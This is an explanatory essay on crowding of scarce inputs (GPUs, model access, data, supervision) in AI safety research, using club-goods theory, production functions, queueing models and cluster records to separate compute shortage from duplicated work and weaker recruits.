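# Crowding of Scarce Research Inputs in AI Safety: Compute, Model Access and Data

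## Rival inputs, shared inputs and crowding

AI safety research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems behave as their developers intend and on detecting when they do not. Besides researchers, it mainly needs computer chips, AI models to study, and data. Input crowding is the fall in output per researcher when the number of researchers grows faster than the supply of these shared inputs. Economists know the general effect from fisheries, roads and swimming clubs. Its strength in safety research matters to anyone choosing whether to pay for another researcher or another machine.

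In a hypothetical university laboratory, one researcher uses a server with eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI experiments run). This size is realistic, since *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. Each of her runs occupies the whole server for three days, and she then spends a day reading the result and preparing the next run. She completes three runs in twelve days and never waits for the server. If the laboratory hires a second researcher who works the same way, the server runs continuously and completes four runs in twelve days. Each researcher gets two of them and waits two days for each run. With four researchers, the server still completes four runs in twelve days, so each researcher gets one, after waiting eight days.

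The third and fourth researchers add no runs, even though everyone in the laboratory is as able as before and nobody is repeating a colleague's experiment (that would be duplicated work, a separate loss). Splitting the server among them would end the queue but not the shortage, since a run on two chips takes roughly four times as long as a run on eight. They can use the eight days to read, write or plan a better experiment, and a large part of the dispute is about how much that is worth.

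*Births are difficult to predict* (2026), a study from outside AI safety, describes a contest in which teams shared a computing cluster whose GPU machines had about 1,200 hours available in total. Teams had to request time five days ahead. One team that used GPUs never produced a valid entry, mainly because of complications with the cluster.

Rich companies ration compute (computing power) too. Bryan Catanzaro leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI models run on. *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026) reports that his team's main complaint is that it wants higher limits, and that the chief executive replies, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, told Tae Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that every team there has people whose productivity depends directly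 on how much compute they have, and that allocating it causes the company's most intense internal conversations. Nvidia profits from talk of scarcity, so such remarks are poor evidence of the size of the shortage, though better evidence that rationing happens.

The claim under examination is that when safety researchers multiply faster than the scarce inputs they work with, each of them produces less. It needs three premises:

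1. The input is rival: one researcher's use makes it unavailable to another at the same time.
2. Researchers cannot easily do without it, or replace it with something else.
3. The number of researchers grows faster than the supply of the input.

If any one of these conditions were missing, the laboratory would have no queue. If eight chips could handle four runs at once at full speed, nobody would wait. If the researchers could answer the same questions on a laptop, they would leave the queue. And if the laboratory bought a server for every new hire, each researcher could again do three runs in twelve days.

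The premises are not equally secure. Chips are rival as a matter of physical fact. Research can depend on them to varying degrees, which economists' models of production express as a single number, the elasticity of substitution. Catanzaro told Goldman that limits on GPUs inside Nvidia pushed his team to make its Nemotron models more efficient, so scarcity can lead researchers to need less compute. Counting both would show whether the number of researchers is growing faster than the supply of inputs.

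### Four kinds of goods

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A loaf of bread has both properties and national defence has neither. Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory dealt with these two extremes, private goods and public goods. Later economists noticed that a good can have one property without the other, which gives a grid of four cells. The grid below shows the research inputs that matter most for crowding.

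| | Excludable | Hard to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | *Private goods:* a loaf of bread; a GPU-hour (one hour's use of one GPU); an hour of a developer's support staff | *Common-pool resources:* a fishery; a laboratory server that any member may use without booking |
| **Not rival, or rival only when crowded** | *Club goods:* a swimming pool; model weights that a company keeps to itself; a paid service that runs a model | *Public goods:* national defence; a published paper; model weights that anyone may download |

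Common-pool resources have the worst reputation of the four because people tend to overuse them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) retells the ecologist Garrett Hardin's argument about an open pasture. A herder who adds an animal gets all the benefit but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so every herder adds too many. A server without booking rules creates the same incentive, because whoever submits one more run gets the whole result but shares the delay with everyone else. Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems and found that many communities avoid this outcome by making and enforcing their own rules of use. On a server, such rules can prevent waste and put urgent runs first, but they don't increase the total computing time available.

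### Buchanan's club good

Most of the things people share fall between private goods, such as bread, and public goods, such as national defence. The American economist James Buchanan developed a theory of these intermediate goods in 1965. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, gives the definition now common in textbooks, in which a club good is non-rival, like a public good, but its owners can exclude people who have not paid. Taken literally, this definition omits what makes clubs interesting, which is that members can share the good without loss only until it becomes crowded.

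The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* explains the theory with a swimming pool. The members must decide how large a pool to build and how many people to admit, and each decision depends on the other. Each new member lowers everyone's share of the cost but, past a certain number, also adds to the crowding. For a pool of a given size, the best membership is the number at which the saving from one more member just offsets the crowding that member causes. This number is higher for a larger pool.

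The eight-GPU server is a small club of this kind. With one researcher, it is idle one day in four. A second researcher uses the idle time, which cuts the machine's cost per run by a quarter but adds some waiting. A third and fourth lengthen the wait without lowering the cost per run any further. On this arithmetic, a laboratory that wants four researchers should buy more chips before it hires the last two, unless it values the work they can do without the server.

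A swimming club can decide how many members to admit and how large a pool to build at the same meeting, but in safety research different people make the equivalent decisions. Universities and funders create posts, while the supply of chips depends on what manufacturers can build and what data centre owners will spare. No mechanism matches the number of posts to the supply of chips, so a mismatch is possible, though this doesn't show that one exists. Buchanan also thought that a group's size changes how its members behave. Marciano reports that he expected people in small groups to adjust to one another and often cooperate, and people in large groups to take everyone else's behaviour as given. Four colleagues can agree on a rota among themselves, but the users of a national cluster are mostly strangers, so someone has to allocate computing time for them.

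### Where research inputs fall in the grid

A GPU-hour is close to a pure private good. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that a chip can do only so much work in a given time, so one user's computation displaces another's, and that whoever holds the chip can exclude other people, if necessary by unplugging it. Members can share a server as a whole freely, however, while it has spare capacity. Buchanan's 1968 chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* points out that a fire station can be equally available to two householders but protect the nearer house better. A shared cluster can be unequal in the same way. In the contest to predict births, using several GPUs took additional configuration even within a single machine, so equal rights to the cluster were less useful to a team whose method needed more than one GPU.

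A published paper is non-rival, and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Once someone has downloaded it, copies cost almost nothing, and taking down the original does not remove them. Papers can therefore offset some of the crowding, since four researchers who share one server can also read one another's work. As the number of researchers grows, each gets a smaller share of the rival inputs but has more non-rival inputs, such as papers, to draw on. The net effect on each researcher depends on which kind of input limits their work.

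Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. Garrido-Merchán classes them as non-rival once a developer has released them. The developer decides whether they are excludable, since it can publish the weights, give them to approved users, or keep them and sell only the model's answers. But running the weights requires chips, so researchers who use free weights still compete for GPU-hours, and those who use a paid service compete for capacity on the developer's servers. Such a service is a club good, which is open only to those who pay and becomes rival when crowded. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the servers of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were not keeping pace with demand, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages.

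An input that is not itself rival can still become crowded if researchers need other people's time or machines to use it. A developer's support staff open accounts for outside researchers, lift restrictions and answer questions. An hour they spend on one team is unavailable to others, and the developer decides who gets it, so their time is a private good even where the model itself could serve any number of teams. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats the cost and security of giving outsiders access as problems that better tools have yet to solve. Similarly, copying a dataset takes nothing from anyone, but cleaning, documenting and hosting it take labour, which Garrido-Merchán counts as rival.

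### What a safety experiment uses

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes safety research as including work on alignment (getting a model to aim at what its developers want), interpretability (finding out how a model works on the inside) and testing. Most experiments in each area use chips, a model to study, data, and supervision from someone experienced.

Chips are used both to train models, which means adjusting their weights over many examples, and to run finished models to produce answers or record internal activity. *SAFER* (2025) shows how one small project divided its chip time. The project looked for the internal features behind safety judgements in reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Finding and testing those features took about 15 GPU-hours, training the reward models for the method (some on deliberately corrupted data) took about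 150, and training the models for comparison took about 270. The total was about 435 GPU-hours, or a little over two days on eight GPUs. Well over half of that time was used for the comparisons that make the result believable.

Totals like this can leave out a good deal of computing. The checklist that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, attaches to its papers includes a question about whether the project needed more computing than the reported experiments, for instance in preliminary or failed runs. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a study of safety training for models that reason before they answer, reproduces the checklist and reports that all its experiments ran on two H100s, Nvidia chips built for data centres. Both projects would fit in the eight-GPU laboratory. But *SAFER* gives limited computing power as the reason for studying only relatively small models, and leaves larger ones for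 later. Waiting times don't capture this kind of scarcity, because the researchers do not attempt the run.

Researchers can download the weights of some models, while others are available only as a service from their developer. Outsiders have no access at all to some models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public. Getting chips sooner would not help an outsider study these internal systems.

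Data for a safety experiment may be a list of harmful requests, a set of answers with human ratings, or the behaviour of live participants. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed and interviewed researchers in AI safety and ethics about human-subjects research, and found that the most direct constraints were time, funding and good participants. One interviewee had to give up a neuroscience-based study of people working with AI after losing a major grant. Another estimated that computational work costs "less than a thousand dollars per paper." That cannot be true of work on large models, but extra chips would change little for researchers whose projects do cost so little.

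Supervision is also rival, since an hour spent with one student can't be spent with another. Allen and Taufer's interview study describes university researchers who lose much of their time to proposals, budgets and compliance before any research starts. It also found that shortages fall hardest on junior researchers, who depend most on their immediate surroundings. Unlike chips, supervisors come from within the field. A wave of newcomers therefore makes supervision scarcer at first but adds supervisors some years later.

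### Where safety researchers work

Safety researchers work at universities, nonprofits, government institutes that test models, and frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models). The kind of scarcity they face depends largely on their employer. University researchers usually queue for a department's server or a national cluster. For a nonprofit that rents chips from a cloud company, scarcity shows up in the price. A government institute may have access to public machines, but it needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

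Safety researchers at a frontier developer have the closest access to its chips but also face the most powerful rivals for them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's computing power among paying customers, capability research (work on stronger models) and safety research. A chip used for one of these is unavailable to the other two. Anthropic, in a company filing that Gan quotes, calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand for it has historically exceeded capacity. A safety team's share can therefore shrink while the company's total grows. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years, to a team working on the control of future, more capable systems. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it received far less, through a regular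 budget that the company reassessed every quarter.

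## Why output per researcher falls when inputs lag

In twelve days, R researchers at the eight-GPU laboratory complete 3R runs or four runs, whichever is smaller. Economists call this a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. The laboratory is an extreme case because its researchers cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Other production functions allow some substitution. Output per researcher falls in all of them when chips lag behind, but the value of one more researcher differs greatly from one to another.

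### Three production functions

Let Y be research output in a year, R the number of researchers, and K the quantity of a rival input such as GPU-hours. Research output has no natural unit, so let one unit be what one researcher produces with one unit of K. With fixed proportions, output equals the smaller of the two inputs:

Y = min(R, K)

A researcher without a unit of K then produces nothing, and a unit of K without a researcher also produces nothing.

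The Cobb-Douglas function, named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, is more forgiving:

Y = R^a × K^(1−a)

The exponent a, which lies between 0 and 1, is the percentage by which output rises when the number of researchers rises by 1 percent. If a is 0.5, four times as many researchers with the same K produce twice as much. Each additional researcher raises output, but by less than the one before.

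Both functions are special cases of a more general one, the constant-elasticity form:

Y = [aR^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Here a is the weight on researchers, and ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can substitute for the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this on a more convenient scale. If computing becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to wages, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ percent less of it per researcher. When ρ is 1, σ is infinite and the inputs are perfect substitutes, so the formula reduces to a weighted sum, aR + (1−a)K. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ approaches 0 and the inputs are again needed in fixed proportions.

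*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies the general form to computing power and labour at AI companies, but its two estimates of σ support opposite conclusions.

### Four hundred researchers, one hundred units of computing

If a is 0.5 and a field has 100 researchers and 100 units of K, output is 100, or 1 per researcher, whatever the value of σ. Now suppose the field grows to 400 researchers while K stays at 100.

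| σ | ρ | Total output | Output per researcher | Output added by one more researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | −∞ | 100 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 160 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 225 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 250 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The row for σ = 0.5 is the easiest to check by hand. With ρ = −1, the formula becomes Y = 2RK/(R + K), which gives 80,000/500 = 160.

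Output per researcher falls in every row, including the last, where researchers do not need K at all. In that case each researcher produces 0.5 unaided, and the 100 units of K produce another 50 by themselves. That extra output adds 0.5 to the average when there are 100 researchers, but only 0.125 when there are 400. The average therefore drops from 1 to 0.63, even though each researcher still contributes as much as before.

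A fall in average output per researcher therefore doesn't show that researchers and computing are complementary, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. All five rows predict a decline in papers per safety researcher when chips are short.

Marginal output, the output added by one more researcher, is far more informative than average output. With perfect substitutes it stays at 0.5 however large the field becomes. At σ = 2 it falls from 0.5 to 0.38, and at σ = 0.5 it falls to 0.08. Between the second row and the last, the averages differ by a factor of about 1.6 and the marginal outputs by a factor of more than six. But marginal output is harder to measure. A funder can calculate an average from lists of staff and papers, while measuring marginal output requires knowing what the field would have produced with fewer people.

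Economists often use "complements" more strictly, for inputs with σ below 1, where holding one input fixed puts a ceiling on total output. With σ = 0.5 and K at 100, total output can never exceed 200, and ten thousand researchers would produce 198. With σ = 2, they would produce 3,025. Whitfill and Wu use this ceiling to argue that, if σ is below 1, computing power would limit output even with an unlimited supply of automated researchers. When σ is above 1, total output has no ceiling, and output per researcher falls towards a positive floor (0.25 when σ is 2) rather than zero.

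### Growth rates

In practice K seldom stands still, so a formula in growth rates is more useful than one in quantities.

The formula needs the elasticity of output with respect to each input, which is the percentage change in output that follows from a 1 percent change in that input alone. Call these elasticities s_R for researchers and s_K for the rival input, and write g for a growth rate. Output then grows at the rate

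g_Y = s_R × g_R + s_K × g_K

Suppose also that there are constant returns to scale, so that doubling both inputs exactly doubles output. The two elasticities must then add up to 1, and each can be read as its input's share of output. Replacing s_R with 1 − s_K and subtracting g_R from both sides gives the growth of output per researcher:

growth of Y/R = s_K × (g_K − g_R)

Output per researcher falls whenever K grows more slowly than R, and it falls faster when K's share is larger. The Cobb-Douglas row of the table provides a check. In that row, s_K is always 0.5, K stays constant, and R quadruples, so ln R rises by 1.39. The log of output per researcher falls by half that amount, 0.69, which means output per researcher halves from 1 to 0.50.

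σ determines how s_K changes as the gap widens, although it does not appear in the formula. s_K starts at 0.5 in every row except fixed proportions. At 400 researchers, it has risen to 0.8 where σ is 0.5 and fallen to 0.33 where σ is 2. Each further year in which computing lags therefore reduces output per researcher by more than the last when the inputs are poor substitutes, and by less when they are good ones.

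*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how one might estimate s_K from an organisation's accounts. An organisation that minimises its costs will buy each input until another dollar spent on it yields as much as another dollar spent on any other. Under constant returns, an input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, so a laboratory that spends 30 percent of its budget on chips would have an s_K of about 0.3. This method works for a company that can buy as much of both inputs as it wants, but it works badly for a university group that gets cluster time without paying, or for anyone who would buy more at the going price but cannot get it. In both cases the accounts understate how much output depends on K.

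According to estimates collected in the same paper, total staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while their quantity of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. The paper also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would leave roughly two thirds for K. Put into the formula, these figures imply that output per employee *rose* by between 7 and 40 percent a year. The calculation is crude, since it mixes all kinds of staff and counts chips that serve customers. Still, a fast-growing workforce doesn't imply crowding, because the inputs may be growing faster, even if a safety team's share of them shrinks.

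### If researchers make one another more productive

Constant returns is a convenient assumption, but it leaves out the papers and code that researchers share. One way to include them is to multiply output by R^η, where η (eta) measures how much a larger field helps each member. The growth formula gains a second term:

growth of Y/R = s_K × (g_K − g_R) + η × g_R

If η is 0.1, every doubling of the field makes everyone about 7 percent more productive. In the Cobb-Douglas example, output per researcher then falls to 0.57 instead of 0.50. To cancel the fall, η would have to be 0.5, so that each doubling made everyone 41 percent more productive. Conversation and shared code seem unlikely to produce gains that large. The less K lags, the smaller η needs to be. If K grew at half the rate of R, an η of 0.25 would be enough.

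Input crowding is still present in these cases, since the first term is as negative as before. The exchange of ideas offsets it, so anyone who looks only at the total will see a smaller fall, or none. Cunningham and colleagues keep the two effects apart for a similar reason. They combine the inputs into a single index of research effort with constant returns, and use a separate parameter for how much progress that effort produces.

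Returns to scale can also be decreasing. Whitfill and Wu raise research effort to a power λ of at most 1, as a penalty for many people working in parallel. With λ at 0.8, doubling both researchers and computing raises output by only 74 percent, so output per researcher falls by 13 percent even though computing has kept pace. Duplicated work could cause such a penalty, and buying more chips would not remove it.

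### What a newcomer costs the others

When a rival input is free to use and split equally, a newcomer produces the average output per researcher. The field's total output rises only by the marginal output, which is smaller because the newcomer's share leaves less of the input for everyone else.

The fourth researcher in the eight-GPU laboratory completes one run in twelve days, but each of the other three completes a third of a run less, so the total does not change.

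When one more researcher joins, the others usually lose less output than the newcomer produces. In the Cobb-Douglas row of the table, the newcomer produces 0.50 but adds only 0.25 to the total, so the other 400 lose 0.25 between them, less than a thousandth of a unit each and too little to notice. At σ = 0.5, the newcomer produces 0.40 and adds 0.08, so the others lose 0.32, or four fifths of what the newcomer produces. With perfect substitutes they lose 0.13, or a fifth. Under constant returns, the fraction of the newcomer's output that the others lose always equals s_K, the share in the growth formula.

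A funder who judges the next post by what existing researchers produce will therefore overestimate its value, by a factor of two in the Cobb-Douglas case and five at σ = 0.5. This error can occur even if no one is selfish, because the loss falls on people who had no part in the decision.

In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, the best-known analysis of this problem, Gordon (1954) argued that fisheries open to all yield no economic rent, that is, no surplus over the cost of fishing. The same can happen to a computing cluster. Suppose that the Cobb-Douglas numbers hold and that every researcher could produce 0.5 elsewhere, on work that needs no computing. Researchers will keep joining the cluster as long as its average output per user exceeds 0.5, until it has 400 users. Together they produce 200, exactly what they would have produced elsewhere, so the cluster's 100 units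 of computing add nothing. With only 100 users, the marginal output is 0.5 and total output is 100, which is 50 more than those users would have produced elsewhere.

Open access is one end of a range, and sole ownership is the other. *Non-Parametric Tests of the Tragedy of the Commons* (Banzhaf, Liu and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard result that each user weighs both average and marginal output, and gives marginal output more weight the larger the user's share of total use. A group that employed a quarter of the 400 researchers would bear a quarter of the crowding it caused. It would value another post at 0.44, well above the 0.25 that the post adds. A sole owner would bear all the crowding and value the post at 0.25. So an AI company that allocates its own chips is better placed to avoid excessive crowding than a national cluster with hundreds of independent users, provided the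 company cares about the output in question.

Actual users may not behave as the model predicts. Banzhaf and colleagues tested it on Norwegian coastal fishers and found evidence against it, and that evidence became stronger for large vessels after a 2003 reform gave them individual fishing rights. Crowding also depends on a site's quality. Martin Weitzman proved in 1974 that free access leads people to overuse sites of average or better quality. *Free access vs private ownership* (de Meza and Gould, 1985) builds on this proof and shows that poorer sites can end up with either too many users or too few. If researchers could choose freely among several clusters, they would probably overcrowd the best machines, and might underuse an old cluster.

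### Waiting

The production functions treat K as a quantity to divide up and leave out time. With fixed proportions, no researcher loses output until R reaches K. In practice, researchers sharing a machine start waiting well before that point because jobs arrive irregularly. Two researchers may submit runs in the same hour and none the next day, and the machine's unused time cannot be saved for busier periods.

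The simplest model has one machine that handles one job at a time, in order of arrival. Let u be the fraction of time the machine is busy, and let one job-length be the average time a job takes once it has started. An arriving job finds, on average, u/(1−u) jobs ahead of it, counting the one in progress. Adding its own running time gives the mean time from submission to finish:

time in job-lengths = 1/(1 − u)

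| Share of time in use | Mean time from submission to finish | Total delay one more job causes others |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 5 | 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 90 |
| 95% | 20 | 380 |

All times in the table are in job-lengths. If ten researchers keep the machine busy 50 percent of the time, sixteen similar researchers will keep it busy 80 percent of the time, and eighteen 90 percent. Adding a nineteenth doubles everyone's time from submission to finish. With twenty, the queue grows without limit.

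Waiting slows research most when each experiment depends on the one before. Ten one-day runs done in sequence take 20 days on average on a machine that is busy 50 percent of the time, and 100 days on one that is busy 90 percent of the time. A researcher with several independent projects can work on another while waiting, and loses much less time. The busier machine also completes 1.8 times as many jobs, so whether the field gains from heavy use depends on how much of its work has to be done in sequence.

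The last column of the table follows from a decomposition in *Pricing Computer Services* (Mendelson, 1985), which studies how organisations should charge for shared computers. It separates the time an additional job spends in the system from the delay that job adds for everyone else. The job's owner experiences only the first. At 90 percent use, the owner waits 10 job-lengths for a result and adds a total of 90 job-lengths of delay for others, because the queue rarely empties and each delayed job holds up those behind it. This added delay is the newcomer's cost described earlier, measured in time.

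Mendelson showed that long waits discourage too few new users, so congestion settles at a level too high for the organisation as a whole. Some managers had believed that queues would regulate themselves. He also found that rates of use that seem low are often the best ones once users' time is counted, so a cluster that is idle a third of the time isn't necessarily badly run or too large.

### Where real clusters depart from the simple queue

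The figures in the queue table rest on several assumptions:

- There is a single machine, and every job needs all of it.
- Jobs arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate, however long the queue.
- Job lengths vary randomly in a particular way (an exponential distribution), with many short jobs and a few long ones.
- The machine takes jobs strictly in order, and nobody gives up.

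The assumption of a single machine matters most. On a cluster with many machines, one comes free often, so a job that needs only one seldom waits long. At 90 percent use, the average wait before a job starts is nine job-lengths with one machine, about two thirds of a job-length with ten, and about a fiftieth with a hundred. Waits still rise steeply on a large cluster, but only when use is much closer to 100 percent.

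Records from Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, fit this pattern. In *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?*, Garénaux and Bodin (2026) analysed one week of jobs from October 2025 and another from March 2026. The part of the machine with H100 chips, which has 364 nodes of four GPUs each, was more than 90 percent occupied on average. Yet when they compared 2,844 October jobs from that part, after removing large batches, 1,053 had started within 45 seconds. The single-machine formula would predict much longer waits for those jobs.

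The batches violate the assumption that jobs arrive independently. Users of Jean Zay often submit long series of identical jobs within minutes, and fewer than 150 such bursts, each of more than 100 jobs, made up 50 to 60 percent of all jobs. For more than 40 percent of jobs, the wait correlated strongly with the job's place in its own burst, so much of the waiting was due to users' own earlier submissions. Four fifths of users accounted for less than a tenth of total waiting time. A high average wait on such a machine is weak evidence that a typical researcher waits long, and it would be a poor measure of input crowding.

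Researchers also submitted far fewer jobs at weekends. In October, on the part of Jean Zay with older V100 chips in groups of four, occupancy averaged 61 percent when jobs that started within 45 seconds were submitted, and 89 percent when jobs that waited longer were submitted. Some researchers could therefore avoid the crowding by submitting on a Saturday.

Jobs that need many chips at once make queues worse than the simple model predicts. *Stability for Two-class Multiserver-job Systems* (Grosof, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf, 2020) describes a system of 30 servers in which some jobs need three servers and others need ten. When four small jobs and one large one are running, eight servers are free. If the next job in line needs ten, it waits, and so do the small jobs behind it, although there is room for them. Running jobs strictly in order can waste half the system's capacity or more,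 and the loss is greatest when the large jobs need nearly all the servers. The queue then grows without limit long before demand reaches the system's full capacity. Many clusters recover some of this capacity by letting small jobs skip ahead to use the idle servers.

Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, measured waiting times and GPU use on a university cluster of 319 GPUs over ten days in 2024. The median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that requested one GPU and two days for jobs that requested several. Yet the cluster used only 29 percent of its GPUs' computing capacity. A job reserves a whole GPU for as long as it runs, and half of the jobs kept less than 5 percent of the chip's processing units busy on average. Only about a fifth of users' time requests came within a factor of two of the actual running time, which makes it hard for the scheduling software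 to fit jobs together.

For researchers in that queue, the relevant capital input (K) was reserved GPU-hours, which were scarce even though K was plentiful when measured in calculations performed. Neither a count of chips per researcher nor a production function that measures K in chips would show this difference.

Job lengths on that cluster ranged from under a minute to more than eight hours. Greater variation lengthens queues, because one very long job holds up many short ones. If all jobs took the same time, the simple queue's average of 10 job-lengths at 90 percent use would fall to 5.5.

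Queue records also leave out jobs that researchers never submit. On the same cluster, 95 percent of job requests were for a single GPU, and Sheinberg and colleagues suggest that the two-day wait for larger jobs may be one reason. If a researcher shrinks an experiment to fit on one GPU, the records show only a two-hour wait.

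## Telling input crowding from duplicated work and other causes

A growing field can lose output per researcher even when nobody is short of chips. Suppose four researchers each have their own eight-GPU server, and together they complete twelve runs in twelve days. If two of them are unknowingly running the same experiments as the other two, the twelve runs yield six distinct results, or 1.5 per researcher instead of 3. Nobody waited for a machine, and a fifth server would not prevent the duplication. One of the terms growth economists have used for this kind of loss is "congestion", which sounds like a shortage of equipment.

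### "Stepping on toes"

Models of economic growth usually include an equation for the production of ideas. In a common form, the number of new ideas per year is proportional to R^λ, where R is research effort and λ (lambda), which Whitfill and Wu also use, is an exponent of at most 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort yields only 41 percent more ideas. Economists call this shortfall "stepping on toes".

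Jones and Williams (1999) called this effect a congestion externality in the working paper *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, and Jones and Williams (2000) called it a duplication externality in the journal article of the same title. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who cause it. The second name fits better, because the working paper already attributed the effect to duplication. Its examples are two researchers who independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, and companies that race to produce a more powerful computer chip.

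Their explanation does not include scarce equipment because the model cannot represent it. R is spending on both scientists and laboratory equipment, so a larger R brings more of both.

The model addresses whether an economy does too much or too little research. Each company expects the average return on its research spending, but an extra unit of effort adds only λ times that average. This gap between average and marginal output, which also occurs on a crowded cluster, would by itself lead to too much research. Other forces offset it, the most important being that inventors capture only part of the value of their inventions. In a typical calibration, with an interest rate of 7 percent, companies devote 6.6 percent of output to research. The best share would be 11.1 percent if λ is 0.5, and 6.5 percent if λ is 0.25. So a low λ doesn't show that a field has too many researchers.

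Jones and Williams did not find λ by counting repeated discoveries. They derived it from three economic statistics:

λ = rate of return on research × research spending as a share of output ÷ growth rate of productivity

They estimate λ at about 0.5, using productivity growth of 1.25 percent a year and deliberately low values of 30 percent for the return and 2.2 percent for the share, and treat the result as a lower bound. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled published estimates and found an average λ of only about 0.2, at which doubling the effort yields 15 percent more ideas. Neither figure shows why ideas increase less than proportionally with effort.

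The production function shows why. Let R now be the number of researchers and K the quantity of computing, and let output be (R^a × K^(1−a))^λ, so that λ covers only the losses that remain when both inputs grow together. If K grows at a fraction k of the rate of R, someone who compares output with headcount alone will measure an exponent of

λ × [a + (1 − a) × k]

If a = 0.5, a measured exponent of 0.5 could mean that computing kept pace (k = 1) and duplication was severe (λ = 0.5), or that computing did not grow (k = 0) and nobody duplicated work (λ = 1). Many combinations in between also give 0.5.

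### Doubling every laboratory's chips

A thought experiment separates input crowding from duplicated work. Suppose a field grows from 100 to 200 researchers with no more chips, and its output rises from 100 to 141, so output per researcher falls from 1 to 0.71. Every laboratory then doubles its chips, which restores the original ratio of chips to researchers, and has time to use them. If input crowding caused the whole loss, output rises to 200. If researchers already had all the chips they could use and duplicated work caused the loss, output stays at 141.

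If both causes are present, output per researcher recovers only partly. With a at 0.5 and λ at 0.8, it first falls from 1 to 0.66, and doubling the chips then raises it to 0.87.

The experiment has to include every laboratory, because a single laboratory with twice the chips might finish its experiments before its rivals and publish more even if the field learned nothing extra. The new chips should also do no more than restore the old ratio. More computing can raise output even in a field that has never been crowded, so an improvement alone is weak evidence of crowding.

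One could also run the opposite experiment, keeping the supply of chips fixed and giving everyone a list of the work under way elsewhere. This would remove much of the accidental duplication, but it would also relieve some crowding, because on a shared server that is always busy, a repeated run takes the place of one that could have produced something new. Duplicated work therefore does more damage where chips are scarce.

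### Evidence from ordinary records

No funder is likely to double every laboratory's chips, but the two causes also leave different traces in ordinary records.

| What to examine | If chips are scarce | If teams duplicate work |
|---|---|---|
| Queues for machines | Longer as the field grows | No longer than before |
| Researchers' time | More waiting, or more second-choice tasks | Fully occupied |
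| Size of experiments | Smaller models, fewer comparisons | No change |
| Results | Fewer per researcher | As many per researcher, but more repeats |
| Theoretical work that needs no chips | Little or no loss | Loss wherever many teams share a topic |
| Laboratories with ample chips | Little or no loss | As much loss as elsewhere |

The bottom two rows offer the best comparisons because they use parts of the field as a control group. If output per researcher fell equally in theoretical work and in large experiments, a shortage of chips would be a poor explanation for the decline.

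The other signs are easier to miss. A laboratory that gives each member a fixed allowance of GPU-hours may have no queue even when compute is scarce. Few researchers sit idle while they wait, so the loss is the difference between the work they did and the work they would have preferred to do. Repeated results are hard to see because companies keep much of their work private. Some repetition is also useful because it confirms a finding.

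A shortage of chips can also cause duplication. If most teams have only enough chips to study a few small models, more of them will probably try the same ideas on the same models. Signs of crowding and duplication would then appear together, and more chips would reduce the losses from both.

### Weaker recruits

Output per researcher can also fall because the problems get harder or the researchers get weaker. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculated that research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while the growth produced per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 41, and concluded that ideas are getting harder to find.

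Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, attribute a substantial part of the decline to a fall in researchers' average ability. The share of the American labour force in research has tripled since the 1960s, and they estimate that average ability fell by about 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. They infer ability from earnings. Researchers who move to other work earn less than those who stay, which suggests that marginal researchers are less able than the average one. They also cite Danish data in which the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after a 2002 policy expanded enrolment.

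In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu also report that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s earned about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for the year of the patent. They caution that differences in experience could explain part of this gap. The model in the appendix applies λ to researchers' total ability instead of their number, so anyone who estimates λ from a headcount will mistake the effect of weaker recruits for stepping on toes.

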